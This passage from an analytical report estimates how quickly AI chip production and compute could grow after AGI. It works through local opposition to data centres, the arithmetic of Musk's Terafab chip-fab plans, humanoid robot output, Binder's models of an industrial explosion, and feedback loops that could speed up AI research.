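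Local opposition is growing too. In November 2026, *AI data center map* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) listed eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects where local people or courts had pushed back. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. The share who told Pew that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reported a warning that rapid growth could lead the United States and other countries to create new barriers.

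Some of the concerns have a clear basis. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's data centre after the company installed gas turbines. Data centres' effect on electricity bills is less certain. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, but some industry observers blamed the grid operator's faulty forecasts.

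Neither Binder's growth rates nor Forethought's ceiling accounts for such opposition. Its effects depend on the kind of restriction. If every site had to wait two years for a permit, developers could apply earlier and still add capacity at the same growth rate, although the first new sites would open two years late. A delay halfway through construction would do much more harm, because expensive buildings and equipment would stand idle. In Binder's model, an average delay of two years for buildings lowers the growth rate by more than a third.

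A limit on total construction would have a much larger effect. If the world's governments together allowed only 100 gigawatts of new AI data centres a year, reaching 4,000 gigawatts would take about 40 years, however quickly robots could build them. One country's limit would matter less, because developers could build elsewhere as long as export rules let them take the chips there.

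## Checking the Terafab plan against the arithmetic

Some local governments compete for such projects instead of restricting them. Grimes County, Texas, offered large tax breaks to Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build there. Musk wants it to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI chips a year, 50 times what Patel expected American data centres to add in 2026.

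### What Musk's companies have announced

Musk presented Terafab in Austin in March 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) put its cost at $25 billion. Intel joined in April and planned to contribute 14A, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes, according to Tom's Hardware. IMPO's *SpaceX Picks Texas Home for Massive, Multi-Billion-Dollar Terafab* reports that Tesla broke ground the same month on a research fab next to its Austin car factory.

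In August, SpaceX and Tesla published plans for the main Terafab site in Grimes County. The first stage would cost $16.8 billion, and the finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet (nine square kilometres) of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Hong (2026) notes in *Everything’s bigger in Texas* that this is five times the size of the world's largest building. Terafab would make processors for Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, and others for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit.

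In October, Musk gave his latest schedule, under which the Austin fab should produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and Terafab should reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, quotes him calling these dates "very aggressive" and putting "big error bars" on them. On Tesla's earnings call, Musk described the 2028 goal more loosely as large-scale production of some kind of useful chip, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026).

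*Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reported that builders had poured concrete foundations at the Texas site by late September. In November, *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Terafab's buyers had visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months.

### Commitments on paper

In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the investment analyst capefearadvisors compared the announcements with county, state and federal documents available in July 2026. The sums differ widely, and only the smallest comes from a signed contract:

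| Amount | Where it appears | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| $119 billion | County notice | Estimate for all phases |
| $55 billion | County notice | Estimate for the initial phases |
| $16.8 billion | August announcement | Planned cost of the first stage |
| $5 billion by the end of 2030 | County tax agreement | Contractual minimum |

Even under the contract, SpaceX can withdraw at any time on 30 days' notice. It would then have to repay up to three years of waived taxes, minus what it had already paid the county. Withdrawing costs little while the site is nearly empty, but the cost rises as the buildings go up.

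SpaceX also told investors that it had only a general framework with Tesla. In its stock-market filing, it said that the companies had yet to agree on timelines, milestones or spending, and that Tesla and Intel had no obligation to stay (Electrek, 2026). By October, Intel and Musk's companies still had not explained how they would work together. Musk said that month that there had been talks with TSMC about cooperating, but later added that Terafab would run the plant itself.

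SpaceX can afford the first stage. By capefearadvisors' estimate, it had about $105 billion in cash after selling bonds in June, but it had promised to keep $25 billion of that in reserve to protect its credit rating. The remaining $80 billion would also cover the $55 billion initial phases, but SpaceX has other uses for the money. Its AI business alone spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026.

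### A terawatt in machines and dollars

At Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt of yearly output, producing a terawatt a year takes 3,500 machines. Chipmakers had about 275 at the start of 2026. If ASML built 110 a year and sold them all to Terafab, delivering 3,500 would take 32 years. The machines would cost about $1.2 trillion, ten times the estimate for the whole campus.

Using the chips would cost far more than making them. At $50 billion per gigawatt, data centres for a terawatt of new chips would cost $50 trillion a year, about two-fifths of world economic output in 2026. Musk's companies would avoid paying chip designers' profits by making their own chips, but even if that saved 60%, Nesov's upper limit, the data centres would still cost $20 trillion a year. Each year's chips would also need 1,000 gigawatts of power, more than a quarter of the electricity the world used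 in 2025.

Terafab's production target is much smaller than a terawatt. It has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (金融界, 2026) puts the total at 40 times the planned capacity of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus's new factory and calls the target a ten-year vision with no firm orders behind it.

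We can convert these wafers into gigawatts with Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which take 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt:

- Logic: 300,000 × 12 ÷ 61,000 = 59 gigawatts a year.
- Memory: 700,000 × 12 ÷ 170,000 = 49 gigawatts a year.

Memory would be the limit, so a million wafers a month would support about 49 gigawatts a year, or 5% of a terawatt. That would still be more than twice what Patel expected American data centres to absorb in 2026. At 20 EUV exposures per logic wafer and five per memory wafer, the factory would need about 190 EUV machines. ASML could supply those by the early 2030s, but they would take more than a third of its output over five years if it made 110 machines a year.

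### How other chips would change the result

Terafab's processors may differ a lot from Rubin. The table shows how many EUV machines a terawatt a year would take under other assumptions.

| Assumption | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures for Rubin | 3,500 |
| Half as much power per wafer | 7,000 |
| EUV machines 1.5 times as fast | 2,300 |
| No EUV for memory | 2,000 |
| Twice as much power per wafer | 1,750 |
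| Last three combined | 700 |

Even the last row requires about two and a half times as many machines as the world had in early 2026. It also depends on memory makers giving up EUV, but they are using more of it.

The rows on power show that a terawatt is an odd target for a chip factory, because watts measure the electrical power chips draw, while users want computation. If engineers halved the power each chip needed without changing its speed, Terafab would have to make twice as many chips to reach a terawatt, and together they would do twice as much computation. Running chips hotter would also help Terafab reach a terawatt, but it might not add much compute.

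Chips for robots probably need more wafers per gigawatt than data-centre chips, since robots have to run on batteries. If each robot's computer drew 500 watts, a tenth of a terawatt of chips a year would equip 200 million robots, about twice the number of cars the world makes annually.

### Sending the chips into orbit

SpaceX plans to put much of its compute on satellites. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company said it expected to launch its first AI satellites as early as 2028. It also said that solar panels in space can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground.

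At ten kilograms per kilowatt, the weight assumed earlier for orbital data centres, a terawatt of satellites would weigh ten million tonnes. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. The current version of Starship, its largest rocket, should carry 100 tonnes, so launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take 100,000 flights, or about 270 a day. SpaceX is designing later versions to carry twice as much, which would halve the number of flights.

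Launch costs might be manageable if SpaceX meets its goals. It wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. At $185 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of satellites would cost $1.9 billion, or 4% of the cost of a gigawatt data centre on the ground. At the first Falcon 9 rocket's $2,700 per kilogram, launching them would cost $27 billion.

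But SpaceX's filing links terawatt-scale growth in compute to establishing a presence on the Moon, a much longer-term goal than a factory in Texas. Even if the chips ran in orbit, making them would still take 3,500 EUV machines.

### What the first stage could buy

TSMC's Arizona fabs give a rough price for leading-edge capacity in the United States. In December 2022, TSMC budgeted $40 billion for its first two fabs there and expected them to make over 600,000 wafers a year. At that price, $16.8 billion would pay for about 250,000 wafers a year, enough logic for four gigawatts of Rubin chips. Nothing would be left for memory or packaging, and newer processes need more expensive equipment.

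The full $119 billion would pay for about 1.8 million wafers a year at the same price, while the target after 2032 is 12 million. Memory fabs may be cheaper, but even at half the cost per wafer, reaching the target would take about $520 billion. Spending $16.8 billion on a first stage is reasonable for a new chipmaker that wants to learn how to run a fab, but it would do little to reach a terawatt.

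TSMC is also planning a plant in the neighbouring county. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that tools and equipment make up $14 billion of the cost, most of it budgeted for 2030. So TSMC, the world's most experienced foundry, expects to spend a third more than the cost of Terafab's first stage and to start production about three years later.

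### Two years to volume production

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. But the fab reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction began, using a 4-nanometre process that TSMC already ran in Taiwan.

Terafab would have about two years from the first foundations to volume production. At TSMC's pace in Arizona, volume production would start in early 2030. Terafab's operators would also be running an unfamiliar process, although Tesla has hired a 17-year Intel veteran who managed tool installation for an earlier Intel process.

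SpaceX's tax documents, which list the taxable property it expects on the site each year, suggest a slow start. By capefearadvisors' count, the total would be under $0.2 billion in 2027, more than $4 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029, and would peak at about $45 billion in 2036. Taxable value can lag behind spending, so these figures don't rule out some production in late 2028. But a site with a few billion dollars of equipment could make only a small fraction of the chips Musk has described.

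The test chip will contain SRAM, a simple kind of memory made of the same small circuit repeated many times, which chipmakers commonly use to refine a new process. A working chip would show that the fab can make transistors and connect them, but most of the large AI processors on a wafer could still be defective.

### The argument for one owner

Logic production, memory production, packaging and testing normally happen in separate factories, often in different countries. Musk's companies argue that combining them in one place would save time, and the Office of the Texas Governor says the same in *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*.

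This could help most during development, because engineers could test a packaged chip and change the next batch without waiting for another company. The gain in normal production would be smaller, because flying wafers between factories adds only days to the months it takes to make and package a chip.

Guaranteed demand is a better argument. Chip suppliers build too little partly because each company in the chain doubts its customer's forecast. Terafab's owners would buy its chips themselves, so they could build without waiting for outside orders. They say they will need more than a terawatt of compute a year, but they have not said when. Musk's AI companies aim to have 13 gigawatts in total by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. The owners' demand also depends on how well Tesla's robots and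 SpaceX's orbital computing sell.

Common ownership also does not extend to Terafab's equipment suppliers. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, confirmed that he had spoken with Musk and said projects like Terafab would strain equipment makers' capacity for years. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, reported that suppliers and analysts doubted both the schedule and the demand. When an analyst asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries.

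Faster deliveries to Terafab would not necessarily mean more chips for the world. ASML already expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028. Unless it builds extra machines, each one sent to Texas is one that TSMC, Samsung or another chipmaker can't have, and those companies would probably bring it to full output sooner.

### A checklist for announced expansions

Four things separate a factory that will make chips from one that exists mainly in announcements:

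| Check | Good evidence | Terafab by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines ordered | Binding orders with delivery dates | Musk reports faster deliveries but has not confirmed EUV orders |
| Process licensed | A signed licence and staff who have run the process | Plans to use Intel's 14A, on undisclosed terms |
| Yield shown | Most full-size processors working, over many wafers | First test chip due in mid-2027 |
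| Power secured | Plants or grid connections for the fab and for the chips it makes | Gas plants planned for the campus |

Orders for EUV machines should provide the earliest evidence, because chipmakers place them long before they use the machines. A fab that is to reach volume production in 2028 needs firm orders by early 2027. The number of machines ordered also gives a quick estimate of output. An order for 35 would support about ten gigawatts a year, regardless of the size of the building.

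TSMC's Texas plan is stronger on process and yield because TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Its supply of machines and power would still need checking, since a company can apply for tax breaks years before it commits to building anything.

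## Adding up the years

People still do most of the building and engineering on projects like Terafab, but an industrial explosion would need machines that could replace them. The time to a thousandfold increase has three parts: the wait until AI can do physical work, the transition to an economy that mostly makes machines, and the doublings that follow. Chip production would keep growing during the first two parts, which shortens the total because fewer doublings would be left for the third.

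### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives counts of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives another Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 for China's shipments. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, 5.3 times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint found almost fourfold growth.

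Suppose makers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Epoch AI gave a range of annual shipments it considered possible by 2030 if demand surged, and the middle of that range is 10 million. Reaching it would require a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. That would take just under four years if shipments kept quadrupling every year, or 6 to 10 years at the doubling times of 10 to 16 months that Epoch AI found for established types of robot.

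Shipment numbers are weak evidence of what the robots can do. The industry body that counted the 40,000 shipments said that humanoids had moved from small trials to routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) described them working on trial factory lines.

Robot production can grow faster than the robots' abilities, as Tesla's Optimus shows. Tesla made a few dozen Optimus robots a week in spring 2026 and several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla used most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories did specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas.

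In October, Musk said that Tesla had installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, but would need at least another year to reach that rate. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) lists the remaining problems as the hands, the robot's durability and its AI. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they can't heal. Tesla has a large fleet of cars gathering data but no such fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla is already preparing a second line in Texas, with a long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year.

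At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) warns that Tesla's dates have often slipped. Even if Tesla meets this one, it plans to start with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Building and equipping a chip fab involves many more kinds of work.

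### Why robots would come after capable AI

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings show how people do office jobs, but data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Cognitive work in an important field such as AI research also covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and software avoids many of the complications of handling real objects.

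They also expect robots to spread more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI soon after training it, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots even if it had a perfect design. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years.

Binder thinks the gap would be short after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction or real-time control, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Suitable machines have existed since at least the late 1940s, when operators were using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material. Amputees farm and weld with a hook made of just two rigid fingers.

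Factories might not need robots with humanlike hands, so Tesla's trouble with fingers and gears may not contradict Binder. A skilful enough AI could use a sturdy gripper, and engineers could redesign tools so that robots don't have to hold them. Binder's examples are weaker evidence about speed, because they don't show how quickly a company could make millions of cheap, durable machines.

A reasonable guess is that robots will be able to do nearly all physical work three years after AGI arrives. The wait could be close to zero if robot makers solve their hardware problems before then, or six years or more if each trade needs its own equipment and training data. The date of AGI is much more uncertain, so the estimates below count years from its arrival.

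### Shifting the economy towards machines

Even with capable robots, the US economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it produces too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, Binder estimated how long the shift toward making machines would take.

A simple version treats the automated industry as a new sector that starts from nothing. Investors put a fraction *i* of the existing economy's output into it every year, and it reinvests everything it makes. If it needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output and can grow at a rate λ, its output matches the old economy's after

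*t* = ln(1 + κλ ÷ *i*) ÷ λ years.

The United States spends about 13% of its output on physical capital, which Binder uses as a rough upper bound for *i*. With κ = 3 and λ = 0.6, that gives 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, it would take 12.5 years. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only eight years because the new sector's own growth soon matters more than outside investment. Binder gets similar results, about five and twelve years.

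Binder then modelled the whole economy as 71 industries. A planner decides each industry's output and investment, while people consume as much as they do today. The planner's final goal hardly affects what gets built in the early years. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in the distant future would first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by getting onto the motorway first, whatever the destination.

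Machinery and metal production double within months, because the planner can concentrate investment on industries that start out small. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder therefore used utilities to measure the growth of the whole economy:

| Assumptions | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple | Utilities grow eightfold |
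|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's working hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and compute replace workers, today's working hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and compute replace workers, factories run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Paying for robots and compute adds only a few months to the first doubling, while running factories day and night shortens it by almost two years. Later doublings are faster because by then the economy is making more of the goods it needs to grow.

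These figures assume that new buildings and machines start work at once and that people's consumption never grows. Binder relaxed both assumptions for the economy that runs day and night:

| Share of output invested | Average construction delay | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
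| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Reusing existing buildings and equipment wouldn't save more than a few months either. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but people need most of what they provide, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories.

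Robots are not a major constraint in the model. Their number passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. That growth would need factories like the one Tesla is preparing in Texas, which at full capacity could build 20 million robots in two years.

Machinery and construction workers could seem scarce in the early years of the transition. Binder expects investors to outbid others for them, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factory jobs. Chipmakers would compete with robot makers for builders and machine tools, though they could probably afford to pay more.

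Real investors might hesitate for a year or two, and the first automated building crews would probably be slower than later ones. But companies would probably have built many automated factories before AGI arrived, which would shorten the transition. Binder left these effects out because they are at least as uncertain as the construction delays.

For compute, a bigger problem is that the model's broad industry categories don't account for the time needed to build more EUV machines and train people or software to make their mirrors. By the earlier estimates, this would put chip capacity another 1.4 to 2.3 years behind the rest of industry.

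### Ten doublings of chip production

After the transition, the time to a thousandfold increase depends on how fast chip production grows and how quickly chips improve. If production doubles every *T* years and compute per wafer grows 1.35-fold a year, the increase takes

ln 1,000 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ *T* + ln 1.35) years.

With a doubling time of 1.2 years, a thousandfold increase takes 6.91 ÷ (0.58 + 0.30), or about eight years. The table compares this with the times for other growth rates from earlier sections. These times hold if each rate applies from the first day and yearly production and deployed compute grow equally fast.

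| Growth in chip production | Years with chips unchanged | Years with better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 9 months (industry without offices and other human needs) | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Doubling every year | 10 | 7 |
| Doubling every 1.2 years (full automation with construction delays) | 12 | 8 |
| Doubling every 20 months (half of output reinvested) | 17 | 10 |
| Doubling every 2.2 years (household consumption included) | 22 | 11 |
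| 26% a year (EUV machines if ASML keeps expanding 30% a year) | 30 | 13 |
| 18% a year (the Samsung engineer's faster case) | 42 | 15 |
| Accelerating from a one-year doubling | 5.4 | 5 |

In the accelerating case, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of production, in line with the learning curve that Davidson and Hadshar cite for the whole economy. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes six weeks. If chips don't improve, that adds up to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125, or about 5.4 years. Better chips would shorten this by only a few months, because they have less time to improve.

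Doubling chip production every year would not dramatically change how fast compute grows for AI companies. Combined with better chips, it would make compute sales grow 2.7-fold a year, and doubling production every 1.2 years would make them grow 2.4-fold. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A modest industrial explosion would therefore keep compute growing at its present pace once AI companies could take no more wafers from other customers. Even if production doubled every nine months, compute sales would grow 3.4-fold a year, well below the sixfold growth of 2023.

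Much faster growth would require better production methods. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* gives a central range of one doubling every four to eight months for the whole economy. At that pace, ten doublings of compute would take 3.3 to 6.7 years if chips did not improve. It would be hard to build fabs that quickly. If a fab took two years to complete, builders would have to start 8 times as much capacity as they were finishing when capacity doubled every eight months, and 64 times as much when it doubled every four.

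Binder's short delays for this faster economy include the time to build each product but leave out the wait behind earlier orders, which can last years for a large transformer or a gas turbine. Leaving out this wait is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but the transition would begin with today's shortages. Binder also assumes that AI could make most production cycles three times as fast, which would cut a wafer's time in the fab from 90 days to about 30. A new fab would then deliver its first chips two months earlier, which is little compared with the years needed to build and equip it.

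### Combining the three periods

A central estimate could assume that robots can do nearly all physical work three years after AGI, that the transition takes four years, and that chip capacity starts growing quickly two years after the rest of industry, then doubles every 1.2 years.

During those nine years, the supply of wafers for AI grows 15% a year, and compute per wafer grows 1.35-fold a year. Total compute therefore grows about 1.55-fold a year, as in the slow forecasts that assume no industrial explosion.

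| Period | Length | Years since AGI | Compute compared with its level at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for capable robots | 3 years | 3 | 4 times |
| Transition of the wider economy | 4 years | 7 | 22 times |
| Further delay for fabs | 2 years | 9 | 52 times |
| Rapid growth of chip production | 3.4 years | 12.4 | 1,000 times |

Compute would reach a thousand times its starting level in 12.4 years, compared with 15.7 years if it kept growing 1.55-fold a year. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, compute would reach that level in mid-2042 instead of autumn 2045. The industrial explosion shortens the time by only about three years because more than half of the ten doublings happen before it affects the fabs.

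An industrial explosion would save more time if compute were otherwise growing slowly. On flat budgets, with compute growing 1.4-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take 20.5 years without an explosion and 13.4 with one. If wafer supply instead grew 26% a year before the explosion reached the fabs, the increase would take 13 years without an explosion and 11.4 with one. Income from AGI would probably push spending, and therefore wafer supply, towards this faster case.

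The accelerating case makes little difference here. If chip production initially doubled every year after the nine-year delay, compute would reach its target in 12 years, just as the growth rate was due to increase for the first time. By then, robot makers could have learned a great deal from many doublings, while companies that make EUV mirrors would have had much less practice.

### Which assumptions matter most

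A formula for the total makes it easy to try other values:

*t* = (ln 1,000 + (*f* − *w*) × *D*) ÷ (*c* + *f*).

*D* is the number of years before chip capacity starts to grow quickly, *w* is the growth rate of wafer supply before then, *f* is its growth rate afterwards, and *c* is the growth rate of compute per wafer. All rates are continuous. The central estimate uses *D* = 9, *w* = ln 1.15 = 0.14, *f* = ln 2 ÷ 1.2 = 0.58 and *c* = ln 1.35 = 0.30. This gives *t* = (6.91 + 0.44 × 9) ÷ 0.88, or 12.4 years. The formula applies only if *t* is greater than *D*.

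The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Central value | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in compute per wafer | 1.35-fold | 1.5-fold: 11.0 years | 1.2-fold: 14.3 years |
| Wait for robots after AGI | 3 years | None: 10.9 years | 6 years: 13.9 years |
| Doubling time of chip capacity | 1.2 years | 9 months: 11.4 years | 2.2 years: 13.8 years |
| Length of the transition | 4 years | 2.4 years: 11.6 years | 6.7 years: 13.7 years |
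| Further delay for fabs | 2 years | None: 11.4 years | 4 years: 13.4 years |
| Yearly growth in wafers before the explosion | 15% | 26%: 11.4 years | 5%: 13.3 years |

Progress in chips has the largest effect because it continues through all three periods. If compute per wafer stopped improving, the total would rise to 18.8 years. The doubling time of chip capacity matters less than in the previous section because it applies only to about the last four doublings.

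Using all the faster values gives six and a half years, and using all the slower ones gives 23. Both combinations are unlikely, but some of the assumptions would tend to go wrong together. For example, a shortage of skilled mirror makers would slow both the growth of wafer supply before the explosion and the expansion of fabs afterwards.

The wait for robots could matter even more than the table shows. If it lasted ten years, fabs would not start their rapid growth until 16 years after AGI. Compute growing 1.55-fold a year would already have reached the thousandfold target by then, so the explosion would come too late to help. The date of AGI has the largest effect on the calendar dates, because moving it from 2030 to 2050 delays every later step by 20 years.

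### Common mistakes

Starting the ten doublings on the day AGI arrives gives a total of eight years, which is more than four years too short on the central assumptions. It is also wrong to assume that compute doesn't grow during the nine years before fabs grow quickly. Adding those nine years to the eight years of doublings gives 17 years, which is longer than the increase would take with no industrial explosion.

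It is also easy to count a one-off gain twice. Forecasts that extend 2.5-fold annual growth to the end of 2029 already include much of the sixfold gain that AI companies could get by taking logic wafers from other customers. Adding the full gain again after 2030 would wrongly take two years off the estimate. Better-run factories could also be counted twice, because they are part of both Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from AI-directed workers and Binder's better production methods.

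The time needed for a thousandfold increase also depends on whether the measure is yearly production or installed chips. At the recent pace, the chips in use equal about 13 months of production. If growth slowed to 18% a year, with no improvement in chips and a five-year working life, they would eventually equal about 41 months. Deployed compute could then grow a thousandfold with only about a 320-fold increase in yearly production, which would take 35 years, compared with 42 for a thousandfold increase in production. In faster scenarios the difference is much smaller, because most of the chips in use were made recently.

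## Judging whether the compute would arrive in time to matter

On the central estimate, compute would reach a thousand times its starting level about 12 years after AGI arrives. Whether that is soon enough depends on what people need it for. They might need it to create AI that can automate industry in the first place. If such AI already existed, more compute might still speed up AI progress, and it would let companies run more AI workers.

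### Whether AGI needs the compute first

An industrial explosion requires AI that can do nearly all mental and physical work. Suppose developers could create such AI only with a thousand times the compute of 2026, and only an industrial explosion could provide that much compute quickly. The explosion could not begin until that compute existed, so compute would grow at its ordinary pace until then. The table assumes that deployed compute grows 2.5-fold a year until late 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

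| Compute that AGI needs, relative to autumn 2026 | Date reached at 1.55-fold growth after 2029 | Date reached at 1.4-fold growth after 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2029 | 2029 |
| 100 times | 2034 | 2035 |
| 1,000 times | 2039 | 2042 |

In the last row, an industrial explosion could help only with a second thousandfold increase, which would not be complete until the 2050s under the central assumptions about robots and fabs.

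Better software would shorten the wait. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites an Epoch AI review that found training efficiency improving about threefold a year. If chips also grew 1.55-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.65-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take four and a half years instead of almost 16 from chip growth alone. The circularity is therefore a serious problem only if software can't replace the missing chips, or if software progress slows down when chip growth does.

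Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI research, at least, can be automated with far less than a thousandfold increase in compute. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

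Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the March interview about chip supply, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He points to mathematics, where AI struggled with high-school competitions in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI proves results but shows little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel answers that AI companies mostly want to know which methods work, so persistent work on well-defined problems is more useful to them than to mathematicians.

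There is also some direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the report's main conclusions.

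All this evidence concerns digital work, and nobody knows how much compute it would take to train AI that could equip a chip fab. Robots may be limited more by training data and the durability of their hands than by compute. If so, a thousandfold increase in compute would not be enough to let them equip one.

AI can also help pay for more chips before it can do every job. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or more by doing a knowledge worker's job. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how automation would affect the economy, starting when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, with the income reinvested in hardware. With the model's default assumptions, economic output doubles within five years. This gradual process avoids the circularity, but extra income would not remove the lead times for fabs and EUV machines.

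### Three feedback loops

Once AI can do research, it can improve itself in several ways. Forethought separates them into three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, synthetic data and the use of compute while a model runs | Developers test the change and may train a new model |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Fabs produce the new chips, which takes months |
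| Chip production | The number of chips, as AI and robots build more of them | Companies build fabs and lithography machines, which takes years |

The software loop could run first because it needs no new equipment. Developers can use a better training method to train the next model on the same chips, and that model can then look for further improvements.

Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹² before reaching physical limits. It puts the learning in a human lifetime at 10²⁴ operations and a future AI training run at 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, matching the efficiency of human learning would give a gain of 10⁵. Better data and algorithms than the brain's could add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and 10¹² is roughly the middle of that range. Even if the estimate were a million times too high, software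 could still provide a thousandfold gain on existing chips.

Estimates of this kind are very rough. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses one based on a rule for balancing model size and training data. In that estimate, an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate.

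### Whether software progress could sustain itself

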